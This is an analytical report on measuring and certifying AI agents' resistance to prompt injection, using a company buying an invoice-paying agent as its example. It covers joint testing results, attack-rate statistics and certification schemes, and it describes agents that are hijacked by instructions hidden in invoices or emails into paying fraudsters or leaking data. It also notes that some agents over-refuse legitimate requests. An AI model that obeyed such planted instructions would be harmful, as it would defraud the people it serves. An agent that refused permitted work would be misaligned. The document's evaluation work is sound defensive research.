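*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. In one part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models worked as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per model in each language. Human annotators judged whether the models had behaved safely. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%.

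A low pass rate could have causes other than successful attacks. In tasks with a hidden malicious instruction, an agent passed if it ignored the instruction, but failed if it refused the user's legitimate request. This scoring suits a buyer who wants useful work, but it counts both hijacked and overcautious agents as failures. Many agents also failed harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. Each result came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points was only about three tasks.

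Two other models judged the same records and disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28% for the two judges. The more accurate judge's rate was about as large as the gap between the two agents' pass rates, though mistakes that affect both agents equally would partly cancel out when the agents are compared. In most languages the judges were too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

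The human annotators did not always agree either, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test.

Judges' mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the true success rate is *p*, the judge recognises a share *s* of successful attacks, and it wrongly counts a share *f* of failed ones as successes. The laboratory will report:

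*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If *s* is 80% and *f* is 5%, an agent with a true rate of 2% gets a reported rate of 6.5%, and one with a true rate of 4% gets 8.0%. The second agent is twice as vulnerable but looks only slightly worse. For fraudulent payments, the invoice company can avoid most of this problem by using a program that checks whether money left the account, but for leaks, someone has to judge what counts as sensitive.

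In another part of the exercise, institutes varied the settings for two models that attempted hacking tasks. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults can make a model look less capable of hacking than it is, but they can also make an agent look more secure against hijacking. For example, a hijacked agent can't send money to an attacker if its payment tool is broken.

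For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), institutes in Singapore and South Korea gave three agents 12 ordinary office, customer-service and personal tasks, with no attacker involved. The researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each task, some about whether the agent did the job correctly and others about whether it handled data safely. If the agent never reached the risky step, they marked the safety question "not applicable" and reported how often this happened.

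Without that extra figure, an agent that reached two of ten risky steps and handled both safely would score 100%, while one that reached all ten and handled nine safely would score 90%. None of the three agents did everything both correctly and safely, and agents often leaked data while completing the task. A company could therefore lose confidential data even if nobody attacked its agent.

### How many attempts are enough

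Which agent looks better can depend on the number of attempts. The table applies the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, to two agents.

| Attempts | Agent with *p* = 5% | Agent with *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% |

For any given number of attempts, the agent with *p* = 2% is more secure than the agent with *p* = 5%. But if one laboratory tests the 5% agent 10 times and another tests the 2% agent 100 times, they will report 40% and 87% respectively, and the buyer will choose the less secure agent.

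A laboratory also needs enough attempts to tell the agents apart. The usual approximation for the number of attempts per agent is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equally secure agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 attempts per agent. Distinguishing 2% from 10% takes about 135, so even a small company could detect a large difference. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the laboratory can rule out only success rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

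All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. For example, two agents might each fail 2% of the time, but the first has a 2% chance of falling for any given attack, while the second always falls for 2% of attacks and never for the rest. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen attack 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once against the first agent but only a 2% chance against the second. With 50 different attacks, the chance is 64% against both. A report should therefore state whether the tester repeated attacks or invented new ones.

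CAISI's experiment with AgentDojo shows how inaccurate the formula can be. Repeating attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost exactly 100%. An average of 80% would result if, for example, four of the tasks eventually succeeded and the fifth never did. The tasks also differed greatly in how much harm they would cause, so CAISI recommends reporting the results for each one separately.

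Attempts by the same person are related too, because people reuse their ideas. If each person makes *m* attempts and the correlation between them is *ρ*, a laboratory needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many attempts as it would if they were independent. Suppose 150 people make 80 attempts each on one model, with a correlation of 0.05. Their 12,000 attempts carry about as much information as 2,400 independent ones. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1.0%, the rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and its sister model Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 competition, takes about 4,700 independent attempts.

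More attempts don't make up for too few scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on agents that call tools. This narrow interval comes from only 18 tool scenarios. It reflects uncertainty about attempts like those in the competition, not about how the agents would do in a new scenario, such as paying invoices.

Statistics can also help compare products that have not all been given the same tests. CAISI does this for ability with item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks to put the models on one scale.

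A laboratory could try the same with attacks, treating *θ* as an agent's resistance and *δ* as what an attack has to overcome, with the signs adjusted. The competition results suggest this would only partly work. Attacks that beat the strongest models usually beat the weaker ones too, which is consistent with a single scale. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did unusually badly when operating a computer, and a single resistance score would hide that.

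### From a test score to an invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company receives 200 well-made malicious invoices a year. If attacks on its agent succeeded 0.5% of the time, as they did against the most resistant model in the 2026 competition, it could expect to make one fraudulent payment a year. At 8.5%, the rate for the least resistant model, it could expect to make 17. The difference is large enough to affect the choice of agent, but the figures are not forecasts. Few fraudsters would know as much as the competitors, who could see the conversation that preceded their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But a fraudster who finds an attack that works will keep using it, which could raise the number of fraudulent payments.

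A successful attack proves that an agent is vulnerable in that configuration, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker, with a certain budget, did not find a way in. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a test cannot prove a defence will never be broken. With equal budgets and enough scenarios, a laboratory can still show that one agent is harder to hijack than another, or that an update made an agent easier to hijack.

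The tests provide little information about how many criminals will try or how much they could steal. The company also can't work out the security of its whole system from a model's score, because that security also depends on how the tools are connected. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the surrounding system that isolate untrusted data and restrict what an agent can do. One such restriction is the rule that a second person must approve any new account. The company should test each agent with that rule in place and count the payments that still go wrong.

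## Security certificates and assessments issued for AI products

Few companies can test an agent this way themselves, so most will look for an assessor who has already attacked it with its tools connected. Of the four documents the invoice company's two suppliers hold, only Supplier B's AIUC-1 certificate comes close to such an assessment. Other organisations have also begun to assess AI products in the past few years, and some of their results are public.

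### How a supplier gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents in 2025. AIUC is a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as prompt injection and agents that take unauthorised actions.

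AIUC shares the work with an auditing firm that the supplier chooses. According to Schellman, the first such firm, the process usually takes four to eight weeks. It starts with choosing which agents to assess, typically those that act most independently, access the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the supplier's policies and safeguards and help to close them.

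Sensiba (2026), another auditing firm, explains that the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of prompts. The auditor writes the report and AIUC issues the certificate. After that, the supplier has an annual audit and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

This suits an agent much better than an audit of the supplier's management, because testers attack the product and repeat the attacks after it changes. But a supplier can satisfy some of the controls with documentation alone. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's guide, lists two controls in the society domain that require a supplier to "implement or document" guardrails. For this reason, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains.

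### What UiPath's certificate shows

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced its AIUC-1 certificate on 9 March 2026. UiPath (2026) reports that Schellman conducted the certification and that outside evaluators tested the company's AI products in more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The announcement names three products, IXP (which extracts data from documents), Agents and Autopilot. It does not give their versions, the tools connected to them during the tests, or how many scenarios they failed.

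The public register contains even less information. The *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, gives only the version of the AIUC-1 standard (1.0), the date (26 February 2026) and a general description of the standard.

The evaluators' 2,000 scenarios may not be many for any one risk. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* lists five risks that the certification addresses: hallucinations, misuse of tools, data leaks, prompt injection and inappropriate content. If the evaluators had divided the scenarios evenly among three products and five risks, each product would have faced about 133 prompt injections. That is roughly enough to distinguish a 2% attack success rate from a 10% rate, but not from a 4% rate. Even if all 133 attacks had failed, the true success rate could be slightly above 2%.

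The tests also change over time. In an earlier announcement, UiPath said they covered more than 1,000 scenarios, and according to Sensiba, AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Two suppliers certified a year apart may therefore have met different requirements and faced different attacks. UiPath was a "founding technical contributor" to the standard, so it probably knew the requirements earlier than most suppliers.

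Fieldguide (2026), whose agents are used by accounting firms, announced in May that it had also received a certificate. Schellman was again the auditor, and both companies' announcements say the assessment covered data protection, operational boundaries, attack resistance and error prevention. Buyers can tell from the announcements that both companies passed, but not whose agents were harder to hijack.

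The full report should be more useful. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. Supplier B could have submitted a chatbot that answers customers' questions, or the invoice agent without its payment tool. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

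### An insurer that issues certificates

AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to the way companies paid credit rating agencies to rate them before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Schellman's account of the process, AIUC also tests agents after helping their suppliers prepare, which is another conflict. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can get accreditation from a body that neither wrote the standard nor sells insurance.

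AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. Suppose AIUC earns €100,000 from a supplier, and certifying the supplier's weak agent adds a 10% chance of a €2 million claim. The expected cost is €200,000, so AIUC should refuse the certificate if it would pay the whole claim. If it has transferred 80% of the risk to other insurers, its expected cost falls to €40,000 and certifying the agent becomes profitable. If the supplier buys no insurance from AIUC, the claim costs AIUC nothing.

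An insurer can also certify a weak agent and charge a higher premium for it. Insured losses therefore give AIUC a good reason to measure the risk accurately, but not necessarily to refuse certificates or tell buyers what it found. The premium might be more useful to the invoice company than the certificate. If AIUC quoted both suppliers a price for the same cover, with similar customers and payment limits, the difference would show which agent AIUC thought was riskier. That price would mostly reflect losses that lead to claims, so it would largely miss the risk of data leaks that nobody notices.

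### What the accountants' partnership changes

The AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria, has partnered with AIUC on an AI assurance certification. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

Accountants had lacked common criteria for assessing AI products. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, published before the partnership, explains that deciding what to measure can be hard without a comprehensive framework, and that the AI vendor first has to consider its own risks. AIUC-1 would give accountants the same list of controls for every vendor.

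The partnership does not seem to have changed who runs the scheme. Sensiba, an accounting firm, became a fully accredited AIUC-1 auditor in November, after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. Its announcement mentions the partnership but still describes AIUC as the body that accredits auditors and conducts the technical evaluations.

Accountants may combine the two kinds of assessment. On 24 November the *Journal of Accountancy* published *What SOC 2 plus AIUC-1 adds to AI assurance, and what's next*. SOC 2 auditors can already add another framework's requirements to a report. If they added AIUC-1's, an accountant bound by the profession's independence rules would give an opinion on the agent's controls. That would make the audit more credible, but the attack tests would still depend on AIUC.

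### An agent gateway assessed claim by claim

FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, sells a gateway that checks what AI agents try to do and blocks unauthorised actions. The invoice company might put such a product between its agent and the payment tool. In November 2026, FIOR announced that the security firm NCC Group had assessed its AI Gateway using principles-based assurance, a method developed by Britain's NCSC.

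The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) sets out the rules for this type of assessment. It contains 18 principles, each describing an ideal state, such as "Ensure only authorised users have access to product data and functionality". The NCSC breaks each principle into claims that an assessor can check more easily. Claims under the access principle include that users have only the access their role requires and that privileged users log in with more than a password.

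The supplier then provides evidence for each claim. To support the claim about privileged users, it might submit a design document, let the assessor interview its developers, and show the results of a test in which an administrator tried to log in with only a password. A tree diagram shows the argument connecting the claims to the principle. If the evidence for a claim falls short, the assessor follows the tree back to the principle and describes the resulting risk.

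Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC Group evaluated 72 claims. An assessor can grade a claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. The published report on FIOR contains no unmet claims, no assumptions and one doubt, about whether FIOR had shown that people with disabilities could install, use and maintain the gateway securely. Accessibility can affect security because an administrator who cannot read a warning may leave the gateway badly configured.

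A buyer can learn things from such a report that a certificate would not show. FIOR claims that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but according to Biometric Update, the report documents connections from the gateway to a control system that FIOR hosts. It does not specify what data these connections carry, so a buyer would need to ask.

The assessment covers whether an attacker could take over the gateway itself. Its main limitation is that it does not cover how well the gateway works, because the NCSC's rules exclude how well a product performs its intended function, even when that function is security. A gateway could therefore meet every claim and still let a hijacked agent pay a fraudster, so the buyer needs a second test to find out which malicious actions the gateway blocks.

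The rules assume an attacker with widely available means. If the threat is greater, they recommend extra examination of any hardware the supplier has developed. The April 2025 edition contains 70 claims, so NCC Group probably used a later one. None of the 70 claims mentions AI models or prompt injection. NCC Group's *News reaction* (2023) says the firm's Adelard team helped the NCSC formalise the method, so the firm should know it well.

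If a rival gateway had the same kind of assessment, a buyer could compare the two claim by claim. The totals would be less useful, since a doubt about accessibility counts the same as a doubt about passwords. The buyer would also have to check that the claims were the same, because Becrypt (2026), whose operating system went through the same process, says they are tailored to the product and how customers will use it.

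FIOR's result applies only to version 26.2, and later versions need a new assessment. The report is dated 9 November, three days before FIOR released version 26.2, so a careful buyer would confirm that NCC Group examined the same build that customers received.

### Control lists with room for tailoring

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, launched an AI security certification in 2024. HITRUST says the certification covers 13 threats, including prompt injection, with up to 44 requirements. Only companies that provide AI systems can obtain it. It covers the model, the AI platform and any specialised computing infrastructure, as well as the ordinary IT underneath. A provider adds it to one of HITRUST's three general security assessments. It is valid for one year with the two lighter assessments and for two years with the most demanding one.

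An assessment can include up to 44 requirements, so two holders may have been assessed against different sets. If one supplier's assessment includes 30 of the 44 and another's includes 35, the two may have as few as 21 in common. A buyer comparing them should ask for both suppliers' lists of requirements and find out which general assessment each supplier took.

HITRUST reviews assessors' work centrally, according to *AI Risk Management and AI Security Certification* (2025), an article promoting the schemes on the website of techUK, a British trade association. This should reduce the differences between strict and lenient assessors. HITRUST also sells an AI risk management assessment with 51 controls, which suppliers can carry out themselves and which does not lead to a certificate. Buyers who go by the number of controls might easily think it is more demanding than the security certification.

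Suppliers can also inherit controls from cloud providers and other vendors whose systems HITRUST has already certified. This saves work, as composite evaluation does for smart cards, but an inherited control does not by itself show that the supplier has configured the cloud service correctly.

The Cloud Security Alliance runs a programme called STAR for AI. At the first level, the supplier answers a standard questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers. The second level also requires third-party certification to ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can compare two suppliers' answers directly, which few other schemes allow, but at the first level these are the suppliers' own claims. The alliance's public registry also contains certificates from other schemes, such as UiPath's AIUC-1 certificate, so a buyer has to check what kind of entry a supplier has.

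### Three new schemes from BSI

BSI, the British national standards body, also sells assessments, and in October 2026 it launched three for AI products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them.

The first service is for biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. BSI examines the technical documentation, the supplier's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. The service is a pilot because BSI does not yet have the official designation needed to issue the legally required certificate, so for now suppliers can use it only to prepare for certification.

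In the second scheme, BSI tests finished applications that use a language model, including the supplier's data, prompts and guardrails. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant or toxic, and how good summaries are. These tests measure quality rather than resistance to attack, so an agent that summarises every invoice perfectly could still follow a malicious instruction hidden in one of them.

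The third scheme assesses how well a supplier manages the risks of a particular AI product. BSI bases it on risk-management guidance from NIST and ISO/IEC, and successful suppliers receive a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's mark. The certificate can show that a supplier has identified prompt injection as a risk and put controls in place, but the guidance sets no maximum attack success rate.

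BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and audits operational controls for AIUC-1. Two suppliers could therefore both truthfully advertise that BSI had assessed their AI, even if BSI had audited how one supplier manages its AI and measured the accuracy of the other's chatbot.

### Requirements without a certificate

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published the AI security standard EN 304 223 in December 2025. It sets minimum requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement, and addresses threats such as poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection. But techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that ETSI was still developing the accompanying specification for assessing conformity. Until assessors share a method, two of them can interpret the same requirement differently and both report that a product meets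 it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a longer and more technical list called the AI Security Verification Standard. It sorts its requirements into three levels, so a buyer could specify a level in a contract and hire a tester to check that the product meets it. OWASP does not certify products or testers, so the reliability of a supplier's claim to meet the standard depends on who checked it.

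### The AI schemes against the six conditions

| Scheme | Boundary | Requirements | Attacker | Method and scoring | Configuration and date | Form of report | Can a buyer compare two holders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Supplier chooses agent, tools and data | Shared list, updated quarterly | AIUC's attack prompts | Auditor reviews evidence; AIUC tests | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Short public entry; fuller audit report | Only with full reports on similar systems |
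| NCSC method, as used for FIOR | One product and its public connections | Shared principles; claims may vary by product | Ordinary means, unless the supplier asks for more | Evidence for each claim; four grades | One named version | Report on each claim | Yes, on self-protection, if the claims match |
| BSI, biometric systems | One high-risk system | EU AI Act | No common attacker | Review of documents, quality management and, where applicable, model and data | The documented system | Preparation only until BSI is designated | Not yet |
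| BSI, language-model performance | Finished application | Selected measures of quality | None | Performance tests | The application as implemented | Evaluation for the customer | On quality, if the tests match |
| BSI, risk management | One product, model or module | NIST and ISO/IEC guidance | Depends on the product's risks | Assessment of risk controls | The assessed product | Certificate, technical report and mark | Not on resistance to attack |
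| HITRUST AI security | AI system and its IT, with some inherited controls | Up to 44, depending on tailoring | 13 named threats | Outside assessor and central review | Valid for one or two years | Certificate; supplier can share the report | Only if the tailoring and general assessment match |
| STAR for AI | Supplier describes its service | Shared questionnaire | None specified | Supplier's answers; ISO/IEC 42001 audit at level 2 | Date of the entry | Public registry | Yes, but mostly on the suppliers' own claims |
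| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI model or system | Shared minimum | Named threats, but no attack budget | Common method still in development in early 2026 | Up to the assessor | No common form | Not without a common method |
| OWASP's AI standard | Tester and customer decide | Shared list at three levels | Up to the tester | Up to the tester | Up to the tester | None from OWASP | Only if the tests match |

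None of these schemes requires an assessor to test the product with the customer's own tools, though some cover part of the connection between them. The NCSC's method treats a product's public connections as ways to attack it, but does not cover the security of the systems at the other end. HITRUST's method includes services that the supplier's product runs on, and BSI's performance tests include the systems from which an application retrieves its data. ETSI's and OWASP's requirements can apply to connections if the assessor includes them in the assessment boundary.

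Under AIUC-1, the supplier makes this choice. If Supplier B submitted its agent with email, database and payment tools connected, AIUC's attacks could have covered the whole path from a stranger's invoice to a fraudulent payment. Otherwise, the invoice company would have to test that path itself.

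## What a comparable independent assessment would have to specify

If every buyer separately tests whether a stranger's email can cause an invoice agent to make a fraudulent payment, each will use different attacks and settings, and a supplier with 500 customers could face 500 different tests. It would be cheaper for one laboratory to test every invoice agent in the same way and share the results with all the buyers, but someone would first have to specify what the laboratory must keep the same across tests.

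### What NIST has produced so far

The American standards institute NIST is a likely author. In February 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative will support industry-led standards and open-source protocols for agents, and research into their security and identity. CAISI lists "consumer comparison", which the invoice company needs, as one purpose of NIST's security evaluations.

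So far NIST has mostly gathered opinions and published drafts. In January, CAISI asked developers and researchers how they assess the security of agents, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. Another NIST group consulted on how companies should identify agents and control their access. It received more than 600 responses and in October published ten design principles, described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

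NIST is also writing control overlays. An overlay is a ready-made set of security controls for one kind of system, with guidance on applying them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents, among other uses. More than a year later, in October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both as proposed, and the only overlay draft it offered for download was an outline for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term, and CAISI has changed its name accordingly.)

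A finished overlay would give agents a shared list of controls, but a comparable assessment needs more. The table lists eight items it would have to specify. Those marked "Inference" follow from the failures of existing assessments, but no current scheme for AI products supplies them.

| Item | Failure it would prevent | Who supplies it today |
|---|---|---|
| Common boundary for each class of product | Suppliers leave out the riskiest parts | Protection Profiles do this for other products; for agents, inference |
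| Requirement profile | Suppliers pass different lists | Partly AIUC-1, ETSI and OWASP; later perhaps NIST's overlays |
| Stated attacker and attempt budget | One laboratory tries once and another fifty times | The Common Criteria rates attackers; a common attempt budget is an inference |
| Declared connections, with assumptions and guarantees | Sound components form an insecure system | Inference, modelled on smart-card evaluation |
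| Tests on reference partner systems | Nobody tests the connections | Inference |
| Uncertainty with every score | Chance differences look real | NIST's statistical guidance |
| Events that trigger reassessment | The product changes and the certificate does not | Brundage and colleagues propose the principle; the specific triggers are an inference |
| Machine-readable, dated report | Buyers see only a pass | Patel raises the idea; the contents are an inference |

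### Boundary, requirements and attacker

A product class should group agents that face similar attackers and can do similar damage. "AI agents" is too broad, because it would put the invoice agent in the same class as a chatbot that recommends films. "Agents that read messages from strangers and can make payments" is about right. For that class, the boundary could run from the arrival of an email to the moment money or data leaves the company.

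A boundary can also be too wide. Patel describes evaluations that stalled because the supplier had to produce evidence about components it did not control, such as another company's library. Supplier A probably cannot explain how another company trained the model inside its agent. The specification could therefore use two boundaries. The laboratory's attacks would cover everything, including the model, but the supplier would provide design documents only for the parts it built.

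The requirement profile should include rules that an ordinary program can enforce. NIST's principles are a good starting point. They call for each agent to have its own identity and only minimal, temporary and revocable access, with a person involved in higher-risk actions. They also call for separating what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and for keeping a record of its actions that it cannot alter. A laboratory can test most of this directly, for example by instructing the agent to delete its own log. The laboratory should also test the principles in combination, because Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires several of them together.

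The profile also needs limits on how often attacks may succeed, and these mean little without a description of the attacker. An adequate description might read: "Can send emails and attachments, knows which tools the agent uses, cannot see its instructions, and can make 1,200 different attempts." People or adaptive programs should make the attempts, because attacks on agents are dynamic. According to a NIST draft described by Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, automated benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks and less well on dynamic ones.

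The laboratory also has to show that the agent resisted the attacks for the right reason. Patel notes that a correct refusal is harder to document than a success, because the record often shows only that something stopped. To rule out a broken payment tool as the cause, the laboratory could send a legitimate invoice after every tenth attack and, if the agent does not pay it, repeat the previous ten attacks.

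### Connections and reference partners

For each connection, the supplier would declare what data it carries, who can write that data, what the product assumes about the data and what the product guarantees. Before anyone connected two products, a program could compare their declarations and report mismatches, such as an email tool that delivers strangers' messages to an agent that assumes all senders are trusted. Suppliers would have to use the same terms, which a standards body could define. The laboratory would test the guarantees, since a supplier's declaration could be false.

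Declarations will not reveal every problem, so the laboratory also has to test each product while it is connected to others. Testing all pairs of *n* products takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tests, but testing each product with *k* standard partners takes only *n* × *k*. With 100 products and three partners, that means 300 tests instead of 4,950. Crash tests similarly use the same kind of barrier for every car instead of crashing each car into every other car.

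An assessment could test an invoice agent with standard partners such as a mail server, an accounting database and a supplier's billing agent. In some tests, the billing agent should log in correctly and then pass on a malicious instruction. These tests can compare products and find common faults, but they can't prove that a particular pair is secure, because two products that both do well with the standard partners may still fail when connected to each other.

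### When a platform objects to a connection

A company that controls a platform can also cite security to refuse a connection. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, large platforms must give rivals free and effective access to the operating-system features that their own services use. They may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity, but must justify them. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must apply this rule to rival AI services on Android, where Google's Gemini assistant has access to features that rivals want.

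The Commission has to weigh two risks. An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do serious harm if someone hijacked it, and Google knows the system best. But restrictions that protect Android's users may also reduce competition for Gemini.

A comparable assessment would give the Commission better evidence than each side's opinion. A laboratory could give Gemini and a rival the same access and attack both with the same budget. If attacks succeeded 3% of the time against each, the security objection would apply equally to Google's own product. If they succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini and 15% against the rival, restricting the rival would be easier to justify. The laboratory could then test whether a narrower restriction would be enough, such as letting the rival read the screen only after the user taps a button.

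### How uncertain each score is

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 attempts against an agent in each of 12 scenarios, and 36 of the 1,200 succeed, a rate of 3%. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%. But if the attempts succeeded 9% of the time in four scenarios and never in the other eight, the interval calculated from the 12 scenario rates is about 0.2% to 5.8%, almost three times as wide.

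NIST has published guidance on this difference. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that it distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer needs the second, because fraudsters will not restrict themselves to the laboratory's 12 scenarios. The guidance highlights a family of statistical models that can estimate it. A simple version for attacks is:

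log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *s*

Here *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds, *a* depends on the agent, and *s* varies at random from one scenario to the next. The more *s* varies, the less the laboratory can conclude about a scenario it did not test.

A report that compares two agents should give an interval for the difference between their rates as well as for each rate. If both agents faced the same scenarios, some of the variation cancels out, and the difference may be clear even when the separate intervals overlap.

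### When an assessment stops applying

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid, and lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They also propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as management, with automatic monitoring of fast-changing ones and further reviews after major changes.

The invoice agent should be reassessed when it gets a new model, a new tool or a wider permission. It should also be reassessed when a safeguard is removed, the connection protocol has a new version, a serious incident occurs, or someone publishes an attack that works on similar agents. Most of these need only a short test aimed at the change, with a full assessment if the results get worse.

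In a concept paper, NIST asks whether an agent's permissions should adapt in real time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. If they do, an agent could gain and lose a permission many times a day, and no laboratory could retest it each time. The laboratory would instead have to assess the program that grants the permissions and test the agent with the widest set that program can allow.

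### What runtime evidence proves

Triggers work only if the buyer can tell that something has changed. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open standard, could help. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) reports that OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it from six existing standards. The Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the project.

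TRACE depends on hardware attestation. In outline, a processor starts the agent in a protected area of memory and calculates a short code from the software it loaded. Any change to the software changes the code. The processor then signs the code with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A verifier checks the signature and compares the code with the expected one, and the buyer decides whether to rely on the result. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, reports that the signed record links the software to the policies applied, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used.

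A laboratory could publish the codes for the configuration it tested. If the codes in the invoice company's daily records matched them, the company would know it was running the tested software with the tested policy. This would achieve much of what Patel had in mind with a command that shows whether a product is still in its evaluated configuration. If the agent sent its requests to a model on another company's servers, the other company would also have to supply a record.

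A valid record does not show that the agent is secure. An agent can run unmodified software under the correct policy and still pay a fraudulent invoice, and TRACE would record each step accurately. The evidence also depends on the chip, its manufacturer's keys and the verifier, and it cannot show whether the policy was sensible.

OPAQUE's chief executive says of AI agents that TRACE can "prove what they actually did". This claim seems too strong for anything that happens outside the protected environment. For instance, the record can show that an agent called the payment tool, but the bank's own log is better evidence that money moved. OPAQUE also sells the kind of computing that TRACE requires. Developers downloaded the reference library almost 135,000 times in ten weeks, which indicates interest but doesn't show how many companies use it.

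### A report that software can compare

A report should contain everything readers need to tell whether it is comparable with another: the product's exact version, its settings and components, the boundary, the profile, the attacker, the number of attempts, the partner systems, the test dates and the events that end its validity. It should also give the results for each scenario, with their uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning.

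If these are machine-readable fields, a purchasing program can be set not to rank two agents when one faced 10 attempts and the other 1,200. It can also search thousands of reports for a faulty library, which would have helped Estonia when the ROCA vulnerability appeared. NIST already has OSCAL, a machine-readable language for assessing security controls, but somebody would need to define the fields for attacks.

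### Testing the laboratories

Two laboratories can follow the same specification and still differ in skill. Other fields check for this with proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. A common score is *z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*, where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score above 3 or below −3 normally counts as a fail. If the accepted attack success rate for a sample agent is 5%, with a spread of two percentage points, a laboratory that reports 12% scores 3.5 and fails.

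For attack tests, that verdict could be wrong, because the laboratory that reports 12% may have found an attack that the others missed. It would be fairer to give each laboratory an agent with weaknesses that the organiser has planted, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop, and count how many the laboratory finds. Suppose there are 20 weaknesses and the pass mark is 15. A laboratory with a 90% chance of finding each one passes about 99% of the time, while one with a 60% chance passes about 13%.

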